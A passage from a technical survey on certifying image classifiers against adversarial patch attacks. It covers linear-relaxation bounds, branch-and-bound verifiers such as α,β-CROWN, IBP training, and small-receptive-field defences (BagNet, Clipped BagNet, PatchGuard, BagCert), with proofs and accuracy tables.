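Better lines can't remove all the slack. Suppose the network has another unit h₃ = ReLU(p − 0.5), a copy of h₁, and the margin is 0.1 − h₁ + h₃. The two units always cancel, so the true margin is 0.1. But the triangle bounds each unit separately. At p = 0.5 it lets h₁ reach 0.25 while h₃ is 0, which gives a margin of −0.15, and no choice of slope gives a better bound. The table compares the lower bounds that different methods give for this margin and the earlier one.

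| Method | 0.7 − h₁ − h₂ | 0.1 − h₁ + h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Linear, lower slope α = 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Linear, lower slope α = 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| Linear, after splitting at p = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this limit matters in practice. They showed that the existing verifiers based on linear relaxation were all special cases of one framework, then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that the framework allows for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. These bounds certified few more images than faster methods did, which suggests that the faster methods were losing little through poor choices of lines. A wide gap remained between the images that the verifiers could certify and those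 that a standard attack failed to break. Salman and colleagues concluded that all such methods face an inherent barrier.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) responded with a tighter relaxation. It still treats one ReLU at a time, but it uses all the values feeding into the ReLU, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum z. This substantially improved verification on a standard set of test networks, but it wouldn't help with the copied unit above, because that unit has a single input. The paper also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

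### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound gets past the barrier by picking an unstable unit and treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, so its slack disappears. The proof is complete once the bounds are positive in every case. Until then, the method splits an unresolved case on another unit. Splitting the copied-unit example at p = 0.5 gives the exact answer, because both units are stable on either side. But n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so the method can take extremely long.

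The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Its α part adjusts the lower slopes to improve the bound, which is how one gets from −0.4 to −0.15 in the table. Its β part carries the conditions from each split into the backward calculation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it came first again­st twelve other tools and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. (A close second was Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.)

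The same competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that used CROWN and adjustable slopes but no splitting, proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, since the designers of several problem sets had removed cases that plain CROWN could prove.

### Why patches produce so much slack

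The usual attack in this literature changes every pixel by a small amount, such as 8/255 of the full range, so each pixel's interval has a radius of about 0.03. A pixel under a patch can take any value from 0 to 1, so its radius is 0.5, about 16 times as large. A first-layer unit whose inputs are all patched pixels has an interval wider by the same factor.

Wider intervals are more likely to include zero, so more of the affected units become unstable, and each unstable unit contributes more slack. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l). For an interval from −r to r, this height is r/2, so an interval 16 times as wide gives 16 times the slack. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the loss of precision compounds from layer to layer and often leaves the final bounds too loose to prove anything.

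A patch leaves most of the image fixed, which helps the verifier. After one 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image affects only 49 of 1,024 positions. But the affected region grows with the receptive field. It covers 225 positions after five such layers, and in a network like ResNet-50 it can cover the whole last layer. The early layers therefore produce a small number of very wide intervals, and the later layers spread them everywhere.

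Splitting also becomes harder as the number of unstable units grows. Björklund and colleagues say this is why PREMAP, an earlier tool based on linear relaxation and splitting, struggled with convolutional networks. A patch certificate also needs a proof for every location. At ten seconds each, the 784 locations on one CIFAR-10 picture would take over two hours, and the 37,249 on an ImageNet picture more than four days. A practical system would try IBP first and use slower methods only on the locations that fail, but those methods would have to prove every remaining location before the image could be certified.

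Das and colleagues studied a way to share work between such proofs. The verifier first proves that a template, a set of wide intervals at some middle layer, always leads to the right label. If the intervals for a new patch location fit inside the template at that layer, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer, this would make verification at most 3.5 times faster, even if every location fitted and the templates added no computation. But patches in different places make different units unstable, and a template wide enough to cover them all may be too loose to prove. For attacks on scattered pixels, their improved method was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using templates. A speedup of this size only slightly reduces the work of verifying 37,249 locations.

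### Loose bounds in training, tight bounds in the proof

Jovanović and colleagues found that training with tighter bounds can produce worse networks, even though Chiang and colleagues' networks lost accuracy partly because training had to counter attacks that existed only in the interval calculation. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), researchers currently train with IBP, despite its looseness, because it is easier to optimise, and use tighter methods to verify the finished network.

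The formulas suggest why IBP might be easier to optimise. An IBP bound changes continuously as training adjusts the weights. In a linear relaxation, the slope of each upper line is u/(u − l), which depends on the weights of all earlier layers. A common rule for the lower line adds to the difficulty by setting its slope to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can then switch the slope and make the bound jump, but training relies on small steps chosen on the assumption that the bound will not jump.

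IBP is simple, but it restricts the weights even where every unit is stable. Suppose three patched pixels p, q and r each lie between 0 and 1, and two units add neighbouring pixels, h₁ = p + q and h₂ = q + r. Neither sum can be negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. The difference h₁ − h₂ equals p − r, which lies between −1 and 1. IBP gives −2 to 2 because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, so q doesn't cancel. A linear relaxation would give the exact range.

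For two successive linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the true radius of the output depends on |W₂W₁|, while IBP uses |W₂||W₁|. The two are equal only if, for each input and output, the nonzero products of the weights along all paths between them have the same sign. Training on IBP bounds therefore discourages a network from comparing overlapping regions, although such comparisons are a natural way to detect edges and textures. This is consistent with Mao and colleagues' finding that tight interval bounds require strong constraints on the weights.

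Recent methods relax these constraints by relying less on IBP in training. Some compute bounds only for small, selected subsets of the perturbations available to the attacker. Others combine the IBP loss with the loss on images produced by an actual attack. The resulting network has looser interval bounds, so branch-and-bound is needed to prove robustness in cases where IBP no longer can.

### Results for faint changes to the whole picture

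Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained with the two losses combined in this way. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Network | Clean | Certified | Out of time |
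|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

With changes of up to 8/255, the standard network's clean accuracy is almost ten points higher than that of the network Mao and colleagues trained with IBP, but its certified accuracy is only about one point higher. Much of the clean accuracy lost in IBP training can therefore be recovered, at least for this attack, but so far most of the additional images classified correctly have not been certified.

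Computing time can limit certification, as the wide network at 2/255 shows. The verifier certified almost six percentage points fewer images for this network than for the standard one, but it also ran out of time on nearly eight points more. The wide network could be just as robust but harder to check. Memory is also a constraint. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN with a batch size of 1,024 for MNIST but only 16 for TinyImageNet.

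Verifiers have also handled much larger networks on a few selected problems. One set of 18 problems in the 2026 competition uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, on full-size images. The problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. This shows that linear relaxation can run on an ImageNet network, but the proofs aren't patch certificates. The designers chose the pixels at random, so they don't form a patch, and each problem covers only one choice of pixels.

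### Results for patches and occlusions

For patches, the results are much more limited. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) avoid checking locations one by one. They divide the image into a fixed grid of blocks and let the attacker change one of them. Choosing the block requires a yes-or-no variable, which makes the optimisation problem slow to solve. Their Group-Lasso relaxation removes this variable by limiting the total change over all blocks, so the attacker may also spread the same budget across several. The relaxed problem still allows every attack on a single block, so a proof of robustness remains valid.

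A semidefinite relaxation can also replace the triangle relaxation. The output h of a ReLU with input z is the only number that satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The last condition involves products of unit values, and the method stores all such products in one matrix. It can therefore use relations between units that the triangle relaxation ignores, but the matrix grows with the square of the number of input values and units. For an ImageNet picture, the 150,528 input values alone would require more than 22 billion entries.

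On MNIST images reduced to 5×5 pixels, the relaxation took 0.08 seconds for the largest network tested, compared with 116 seconds for the version that kept the yes-or-no variables. On a smaller network, it changed the result by only 0.34% on average. Nakagawa and colleagues also tested full-size MNIST images on fully connected networks, with 2×2 blocks and one rival class at a time. For a small network trained against attacks, their method, Group-Lasso, verified 91 of 100 images, compared with 47 for CROWN and 2 for CROWN-IBP. The comparison favours Group-Lasso because the other verifiers had to allow for changes to the whole image. On a larger network with ordinary training, CROWN verified 84 images and Group-Lasso 69, even though CROWN had to allow for a stronger attack.

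This attacker is also much weaker than the one in the usual patch model. In the test with 91 verified images, the attacker could change a block by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1, whereas an attacker who can set four pixels freely can change them by up to 2. The block also had to lie on the grid, which has 196 positions, compared with 729 for a 2×2 patch. Using only intervals, Chiang and colleagues certified about the same share of MNIST images against all 729 positions, free pixel values and all nine other classes. They had trained their networks for that certificate, which suggests that the training matters more than the tightness of the bounds.

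Research on attacks that change scattered pixels gives similar evidence. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) found that earlier bound propagation methods for these attacks, including Chiang and colleagues' version, often failed in its tests even when only one pixel could change. The same kind of bound had worked well on MNIST with a fully connected network trained for the purpose.

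Björklund and colleagues use linear relaxation and splitting on convolutional networks to estimate, for a patch in a given place, what proportion of all possible pixel values provably leaves the label unchanged. Their tool, PREMAP2, finished about three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems within the time limit as its predecessor. The proportion is useful when the patch is accidental, such as graffiti or sunlight. A certificate against an attacker would require a proportion of exactly 100%, because the attacker needs only one set of pixel values that changes the label.

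Occlusion verification deals with a simpler kind of patch. In a uniform occlusion, all the covered pixels have the same colour. *OccRob* (2023) defines a network as robust on an image if its label stays the same wherever the occlusion lies, including positions between pixels, where its edge blends with the picture. The paper proves that checking this is NP-complete for ReLU networks even with a single colour, so no known method is fast in every case. For binarised networks, whose weights and activations have only two possible values, *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) finds that restricting occlusions to one colour reduces the complexity. A certificate against uniform occlusions does not cover adversarial patches, whose pixels can all differ.

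Patches are also largely missing from the benchmarks researchers use to compare their tools. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe lets an attacker choose every pixel in a square and place the square anywhere in the image. Their report lists several others without describing them. One, cctsdb_yolo, has only two free inputs, too few for a patch with arbitrary pixels.

Interval bounds and linear relaxation appear to have produced no published patch certificate at ImageNet scale. Tighter verification alone would add little to the certified accuracy of the networks that Chiang and colleagues trained. A larger gain would probably require the newer kind of training, but the verifier would then have more to prove at each of thousands of patch locations. Restricting the network's receptive fields avoids that work, because the patch then leaves most features unaffected.

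## Small receptive fields: BagNet, Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard

BagNet, the network used in the first patch defences with small receptive fields, came from research on explaining classifiers. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced it in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* to trace a decision back to parts of the image. Each small part contributes separately to the result, which also makes the network suitable for proofs about patches.

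### How BagNet shrinks the receptive field

BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50. The original network has a 7×7 convolution at the start and a 3×3 convolution in each of its 16 blocks, which together give it a receptive field of 483×483 pixels. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution computes new features from those at a single position, so it doesn't widen the receptive field.

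The few remaining 3×3 convolutions determine the size of the receptive field. Each one extends it by one grid step on either side, and each layer with a stride of two doubles the number of pixels in a grid step. BagNet-33 keeps five 3×3 convolutions, on grids with spacings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, so its receptive field grows from 1 pixel to 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33. BagNet-17 drops the last of the five convolutions and BagNet-9 the last two.

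BagNet-17 reduces a 224×224 image to a 26×26 grid of positions, eight pixels apart. At each position, a linear layer turns 2,048 features into one local score per class. The network averages these scores over the grid and picks the class with the highest average.

With 17×17 pieces, BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five classes for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures, about as good as AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. With 33×33 pieces, the figure was 87.6%.

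BagNet ignores how the parts of an image fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. BagNet often identifies a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

Ordinary networks also use larger structures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut pictures into square blocks and shuffled them. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy when the blocks formed a 3×3 grid, but only 28% with a 6×6 grid. Blocks in the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, which is larger than BagNet-33's receptive field, so this ResNet-50 evidently relied heavily on structures too large to fit inside a block. The comparison is rough, since shuffling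 also creates false edges between blocks, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. BagNet cannot use these larger structures, so it learns to get as much as it can from small pieces.

### How many features a patch can affect

Let p be the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the spacing between neighbouring features, all in pixels. Along one side of the picture, feature number i depends on pixels is to is + r − 1, and the patch covers pixels a to a + p − 1. The two overlap when

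a − r + 1 ≤ is ≤ a + p − 1.

This range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers. At most one in every s of them is a multiple of s, so the patch affects at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features along each side, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Xiang and colleagues use this formula in PatchGuard. With s = 1, it gives the same nine positions per side as the earlier example of a 5×5 patch and a vote over 5×5 windows.

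BagNet has s = 8. The table shows what a 32×32 patch can affect on a 224×224 picture.

| Network | Receptive field | Final grid | Affected window | Share of local scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 | 27×27 | 5×5 | 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 | 26×26 | 6×6 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 | 24×24 | 8×8 | 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 483×483 | 7×7 | 7×7 | 100% |

The window is always larger than the patch because a feature counts as affected even if the patch covers only one pixel at the edge of its receptive field.

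### Why an average is still unsafe

With BagNet-17, the attacker cannot change 640 of the 676 local scores. The other 36 can still determine the prediction, because averaging does not limit how large each score can be. Suppose the true class leads a rival by 2 points on average at the unaffected positions, or 1,280 points in total. One corrupted score that favours the rival by 1,300 points would overturn the prediction, as would 36 corrupted scores that favour it by 36 points each.

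Xiang and colleagues observed this kind of effect when they attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a third of the local predictions were still correct, but the network misclassified 95.5% of the images. On ImageNet, the attack raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images. The patches had produced extremely large local scores for the wrong class.

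### Clipped BagNet limits each score

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, defended BagNet by limiting its local scores before adding them up. As Xiang and colleagues describe the method, it replaces each local score u with

tanh(0.05u − 1),

where tanh is an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.76, a score of 20 becomes 0, and a score of 40 becomes 0.76. A score of 1,300 becomes almost exactly 1, so it counts for little more than a score of 100.

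The certificate follows from these limits. At each position the patch affects, the attacker can at worst push the true class's clipped score down to −1 and the rival's up to 1, which puts the rival ahead by 2. If the patch affects k positions, the rival gains at most 2k in total. The true class therefore still wins if δ, its lead over the rival across the unaffected positions, is greater than 2k.

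For BagNet-17 and a 32×32 patch, k is 36, so the lead has to exceed 72, an average of about 0.11 at each of the 640 unaffected positions. Clipping makes this harder because it also shrinks the differences between class scores at those positions. Even where the curve is steepest, at scores near 20, a clipped lead of 0.11 corresponds to a lead of more than 2 points in the original scores, and many positions in a photograph show only background.

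Against 2% patches on ImageNet, Clipped BagNet had a clean accuracy of 49.5% and a certified accuracy of 7.1%. An ordinary BagNet-17 had a clean accuracy of 56.5%, seven points higher, which suggests that large scores carry useful information. Xiang and colleagues tested this on ImageNette by limiting local scores to between 0 and 5. Clean accuracy fell from 95.9% to 87.9% for BagNet-17 and from 92.5% to 73.8% for BagNet-9, but by only 0.6 points for ResNet-50. They argue that, with small receptive fields, only a few positions give the right answer, so those positions need large scores to outweigh the others.

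### PatchGuard deletes the strongest window

PatchGuard leaves large scores alone unless they are concentrated in one place. To win with only a few positions, an attacker has to produce unusually high scores close together, so the defence looks for the area with the highest scores and deletes it. It does this separately for each class:

1. Replace all negative local scores with zero.
2. Add up the scores in every window of w×w positions, and find the window with the largest sum.
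3. Delete that window if it holds more than a share T of the class's total.
4. Add up the scores that are left.

PatchGuard predicts the class with the largest remaining sum. T is zero by default, so PatchGuard deletes a window for every class that has any positive scores, whether or not the image contains a patch.

The proof rests on a lemma about how much an attacker can raise a rival's sum. Let t be the rival's evidence, meaning its total score after step 1, outside the patch's window. The attacker can't change t. Let e be the evidence that the attacker creates inside the window, and e′ the evidence in whichever window PatchGuard deletes. The remaining sum is t + e − e′, and there are four cases:

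- PatchGuard deletes exactly the attacked window. Then e′ = e, and t remains.
- PatchGuard deletes a window elsewhere. It picked that window for having the largest sum, so e′ is at least e, and at most t remains.
- PatchGuard deletes a window that partly overlaps the attacked one. Again e′ is at least e. Some corrupted scores survive, but the clean scores deleted along with the rest are worth at least as much, so at most t remains.
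- PatchGuard deletes nothing because no window holds more than the share T. Then e ≤ T(t + e), which rearranges to e ≤ tT/(1 − T), so at most t/(1 − T) remains.

The lemma therefore limits a rival class's sum to t/(1 − T), whatever the patch contains. With T = 0 the limit is t, so the attacker cannot raise the sum above the evidence the class already had outside the patch's window.

### The true class can lose two windows

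The attacker can also lower the true class's sum, at worst by reducing all its evidence inside the attacked window to zero. Without step 1, a single hugely negative score could cancel the evidence from the whole picture. PatchGuard then also deletes the strongest window among the true class's remaining scores, although its evidence is genuine. The true class is left with the evidence outside both windows, while the rival may keep all its evidence outside the attacked one.

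A row of eight positions with a window of two shows how this works.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

On the clean picture, PatchGuard deletes positions 3 and 4 for the true class, which leaves 15, and positions 6 and 7 for the rival class, which leaves 5.

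If the patch affects positions 1 and 2, the attacker sets the true class's scores there to zero, leaving a total of 19. PatchGuard then deletes positions 3 and 4, whose scores add up to 9, so the true class ends with 10.

The rival class scores 8 outside the attacked window, and the attacker wants to raise that score. A score of 1,000 at position 1 makes positions 1 and 2 the strongest window, so PatchGuard deletes them and 8 remains. Scores of 2 at both positions bring the rival's total to 12, but the strongest window now holds 4, so 8 remains again. With a score of 0 at position 1 and 5 at position 2, PatchGuard deletes positions 2 and 3, and only 6 remains. By the lemma, the attacker cannot leave the rival with more than 8, so the true class wins with 10.

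The true class also keeps 10 and the rival gets at most 8 at the other six patch positions, so PatchGuard certifies the picture.

Limiting the scores would not have been enough in this example. A limit of 5 per position leaves all the clean scores unchanged. If the patch covers positions 3 and 4, the true class has 15 outside the window and the rival has 6. The attacker can then add two scores of 5 to the rival, bringing its total to 16.

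For a 32×32 patch and BagNet-17, the two windows together contain up to 72 of the 676 positions, including the true class's strongest. A 6×6 window fits into the 26×26 grid in 21 × 21 = 441 ways, and these cover all 37,249 patch locations because patches a few pixels apart fall into the same window. The check takes little computation because the network runs only once, on the clean picture, and the rest is addition. Interval bound propagation (IBP) would need a separate pass for each patch location.

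### Accuracy on three datasets

The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent. PatchGuard uses BagNet-17 here, and the patches on ImageNet and ImageNette cover 2% of the pixels. The IBP figures are for Chiang and colleagues' large network.

| Defence | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 2×2 | CIFAR-10 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | – | – | 65.8 / 51.9 | 47.8 / 30.3 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 / 7.1 | 94.9 / 60.9 | 84.2 / 44.2 | 84.2 / 9.3 |
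| PatchGuard | 54.6 / 26.0 | 95.0 / 86.7 | 84.5 / 63.8 | 83.9 / 47.3 |

PatchGuard certified over three times as many ImageNet pictures as Clipped BagNet. Its certified accuracy was 32.3% for patches covering 1% of the pixels, 26.0% for 2% and 19.7% for 3%. A certified accuracy of 26.0% is still low for any practical use. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PatchGuard certifies only 47.6% of the ImageNet pictures it classifies correctly.

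On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, PatchGuard's clean accuracy was 36 points higher than the IBP network's, and its certified accuracy was 17 points higher. Part of this lead may come from the training data. Xiang and colleagues took a BagNet already trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and retrained it on CIFAR-10, whereas the IBP network was trained only on CIFAR-10. High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee high certified accuracy. Clipped BagNet classified far more clean pictures correctly than the IBP network, but certified less than a third as many against 5×5 patches.

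Strictly speaking, the CIFAR-10 certificates for BagNet seem to cover only patches that the attacker adds after the pictures are enlarged. BagNet performs poorly on pictures as small as 32×32, so Xiang and colleagues enlarged them to 192×192 and scaled the patch by the same factor, from 5×5 to 30×30. They used bicubic enlargement, in which each new pixel depends on a 4×4 block of old ones. A 5×5 patch on the original picture can therefore change up to 48×48 pixels in the enlarged one, for which the formula gives a window of 8×8 instead of 6×6. Certified accuracy against such patches would be lower.

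### How much comes from training

Masking accounts for only part of the improvement over Clipped BagNet. Xiang and colleagues also trained BagNet for 20 extra passes through the data with a 6×6 mask over the window that held the most evidence for the true class. This encourages the network to use evidence from more of each picture. The table separates the two effects for 2% patches on the first two datasets and 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, listing clean accuracy first.

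| Defence | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 / 7.1 | 94.9 / 60.9 | 84.2 / 9.3 |
| PatchGuard, ordinary training | 54.4 / 13.3 | 93.9 / 83.8 | 82.6 / 31.7 |
| PatchGuard, training with masks | 54.6 / 26.0 | 95.0 / 86.7 | 83.9 / 47.3 |

Nearly all of the gain on ImageNette came from masking, but about two thirds of the gain on ImageNet came from the extra training, which doubled certified accuracy there. Clipped BagNet had only ordinary training, so comparing the two defences' headline results overstates the benefit of masking alone. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* trained a similar network directly for its certificate.

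Training with masks slightly raised clean accuracy on all three datasets, whereas certified training with IBP lowered it sharply. PatchGuard removes a window even from clean images, so a network that can classify an image without the strongest evidence is also more accurate when there is no patch. The extra passes through the data may have helped too.

### Choosing the receptive field

A larger receptive field improves clean accuracy but lets the patch affect more features. The next table lists PatchGuard's results for each BagNet, with clean accuracy first. An 8×8 patch covers about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image.

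| Network | ImageNette, 2% patch | CIFAR-10, 2×2 | CIFAR-10, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 96.3 / 86.0 | 89.8 / 61.0 | 87.9 / 20.6 |
| BagNet-17 | 95.0 / 86.7 | 84.5 / 63.8 | 83.3 / 26.8 |
| BagNet-9 | 91.8 / 82.8 | 75.7 / 62.4 | 75.0 / 37.5 |

On ImageNette, BagNet-17 had the highest certified accuracy, but BagNet-33 was within a percentage point of it and was more accurate on clean images. The better choice depends on how often one expects an attack.

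The choice matters much more for large patches on CIFAR-10, where BagNet-9 certified almost twice as many images as BagNet-33. An 8×8 patch becomes 48×48 when the image is enlarged. In BagNet-33's 20×20 grid, it affects a 10×10 window, so the attacked window and the deleted one can together cover half of all positions. In BagNet-9's 23×23 grid, the window is 7×7, and the two cover less than a fifth. BagNet-9's clean accuracy is 13 points lower than BagNet-33's.

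### Choosing the threshold and the mask

Setting the threshold T above zero keeps PatchGuard from deleting a window from every clean picture. Xiang and colleagues tried several values of T with BagNet-17 on ImageNette against 2% patches. All figures except T are percentages, and the last column shows how often PatchGuard flagged and deleted a window on clean pictures.

| T | Clean | Certified | Windows deleted on clean pictures |
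|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 94.2 | 79.9 | 22.9 |
| 0.4 | 95.3 | 68.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 95.5 | 38.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 95.5 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 95.5 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 0.8, PatchGuard no longer deletes anything from clean pictures. This raises clean accuracy by half a point but reduces certified accuracy from 86.7% to 6.2%. Certified accuracy falls because a rival's limit in the lemma is t/(1 − T), which grows with T. In the example with eight positions, T = 0.4 would raise the rival's limit from 8 to 13.3, above the true class's 10. Clean accuracy probably dips at T = 0.2 because PatchGuard then deletes a window for some classes but not others, which makes their sums less comparable.

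The defender also has to choose the size of the mask before knowing the size of the patch. A mask larger than necessary lowers certified accuracy only slightly. PatchGuard certified 87.1% of ImageNette pictures against 1% patches with a mask meant for 3% patches, and 89.0% with a mask of the right size. If the mask is too small, the proof is invalid, because corrupted scores can lie outside the deleted window and nothing limits how large they are. Zhou and colleagues note that others have called the guarantee "brittle" for this reason. Clipped BagNet has no mask to choose, so one can test the same classifier against patches of any size.

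PatchGuard can mask votes instead of raw scores. Each position then contributes one vote for its top class, which limits its influence even before masking. But with BagNet-17 on ImageNette, using votes instead of raw scores lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 85.8% and certified accuracy from 86.7% to 74.1%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to BagNet's training, which uses the average of the raw scores and so doesn't require individual positions to rank the right class first.

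### Computing time

On one graphics card, Xiang and colleagues measured 11.8 milliseconds per ImageNette picture for ResNet-50, 12.1 for BagNet-17 and 16.6 for PatchGuard, so masking adds only a few milliseconds. PatchGuard's masking also works with de-randomised smoothing. This combination certified more CIFAR-10 pictures (57.7% against 5×5 patches) but took 404.4 milliseconds per ImageNette picture.

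Brendel and Bethge found a larger speed difference between the underlying networks. With batches of 64 images, their BagNets processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50. They attribute this to BagNet's finer grids, which have many more positions to compute. Xiang and colleagues report times per image, and if they processed images one at a time, fixed delays would have hidden much of this difference. For bulk classification, PatchGuard may need about four times as much computing time as ResNet-50, which is still far less than any method needs if it runs the network hundreds of times.

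### Where the clean accuracy goes

PatchGuard's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 21.5 points below that of ResNet-50. The accuracy of the undefended BagNet-17 shows how much of this loss comes from the small receptive field and how much from the masking. The first three columns of figures are percentages and the last two are percentage points. PatchGuard's figures are for 2% patches, or 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10.

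| Dataset | ResNet-50 | BagNet-17 | PatchGuard | Lost to small receptive field | Lost to masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.0 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| ImageNette | 99.6 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The small receptive field accounts for about 90% of the accuracy loss on ImageNet. The last column combines everything PatchGuard adds to BagNet, including the removal of negative scores and the extra training. Without that training, the 1.9 points would be 2.1.

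Masking lowers accuracy so little because the evidence for a class is usually spread over more than one window. Xiang and colleagues deleted every possible 6×6 window in turn from BagNet-17's scores on ImageNette, removing the same positions for all classes. The network classified 92.7% of the pictures correctly whichever window was missing, 3.2 points fewer than with none missing. In the same test on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 73.0%. After enlargement, a receptive field of 17 pixels spans less than three of the original CIFAR-10 pixels, so the scores at each position are based on very little information.

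The difference between ImageNette and ImageNet must come from their classes, because the image size, the network and the windows are the same for both. ImageNette has ten classes, including golf ball, church, parachute, gas pump and English springer, a breed of spaniel. A 17×17 piece of brown and white fur is good evidence for the springer, because none of the other nine classes is a furry animal. In the full ImageNet, the same piece could belong to any of several spaniels or many other dogs, and telling them apart may require the shape of the head or the proportions of the body.

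BagNet-17's results support this explanation. On ImageNet, it ranked the right label first for 56.5% of pictures and among the top five for 80.5%. For roughly a quarter of the pictures, then, small pieces were enough to narrow the choice to a few classes but not to identify the right one. PatchGuard also loses little accuracy on other tasks with few classes. When defending against 2% patches, it had a clean accuracy of 97.5% at telling cats from dogs, compared with 98.4% for ResNet-50. At classifying five kinds of flower, it had 91.4%, compared with 94.5%.

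The number of similar classes affects the certificates even more. On ImageNet, the true class must still score higher than each of the 999 other classes after losing up to two windows of evidence, while the other class may lose only one. A similar breed of dog often has nearly as much evidence as the correct one, so losing the second window can change which scores higher. On ImageNette, which has few similar classes, PatchGuard certified 91% of the pictures it classified correctly.

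## BagCert: training a small-receptive-field network for its own certificate

Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard start from an ordinary BagNet and make its aggregation safer afterwards. Jan Hendrik Metzen and Maksym Yatsura, of the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, designed BagCert in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* by first deriving a test for certifying an image, then training a network with a small receptive field to pass it. They had in mind a fallback component for automated vehicles, which has to be fast, provably robust and accurate on clean images.

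### Local scores of 0 or 1

BagCert has two parts. The first, the region scorer, is a convolutional network that gives every class a local score of 0 or 1 at each position of its output grid. The scores at one position don't have to add up to 1, so a piece of brown fur can score 1 for both "cat" and "dog", and a piece of blank wall can score 0 for every class.

The aggregator turns each class's grid of local scores into a total, and the network predicts the class with the highest total. The aggregator must be monotone, meaning that raising a local score never lowers that class's total. Metzen and Yatsura use a plain sum in their experiments.

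For a patch at location l, let R(l) be the set of output positions whose receptive fields overlap the patch, and |R(l)| the number of them. R(l) depends only on the network's design, so it is the same for any weights and any image. On CIFAR-10, BagCert's output grid has one position per pixel, 1,024 in total. If each receptive field is 7×7, a 5×5 patch can affect at most 11×11 = 121 of them.

### Three conditions for a certificate

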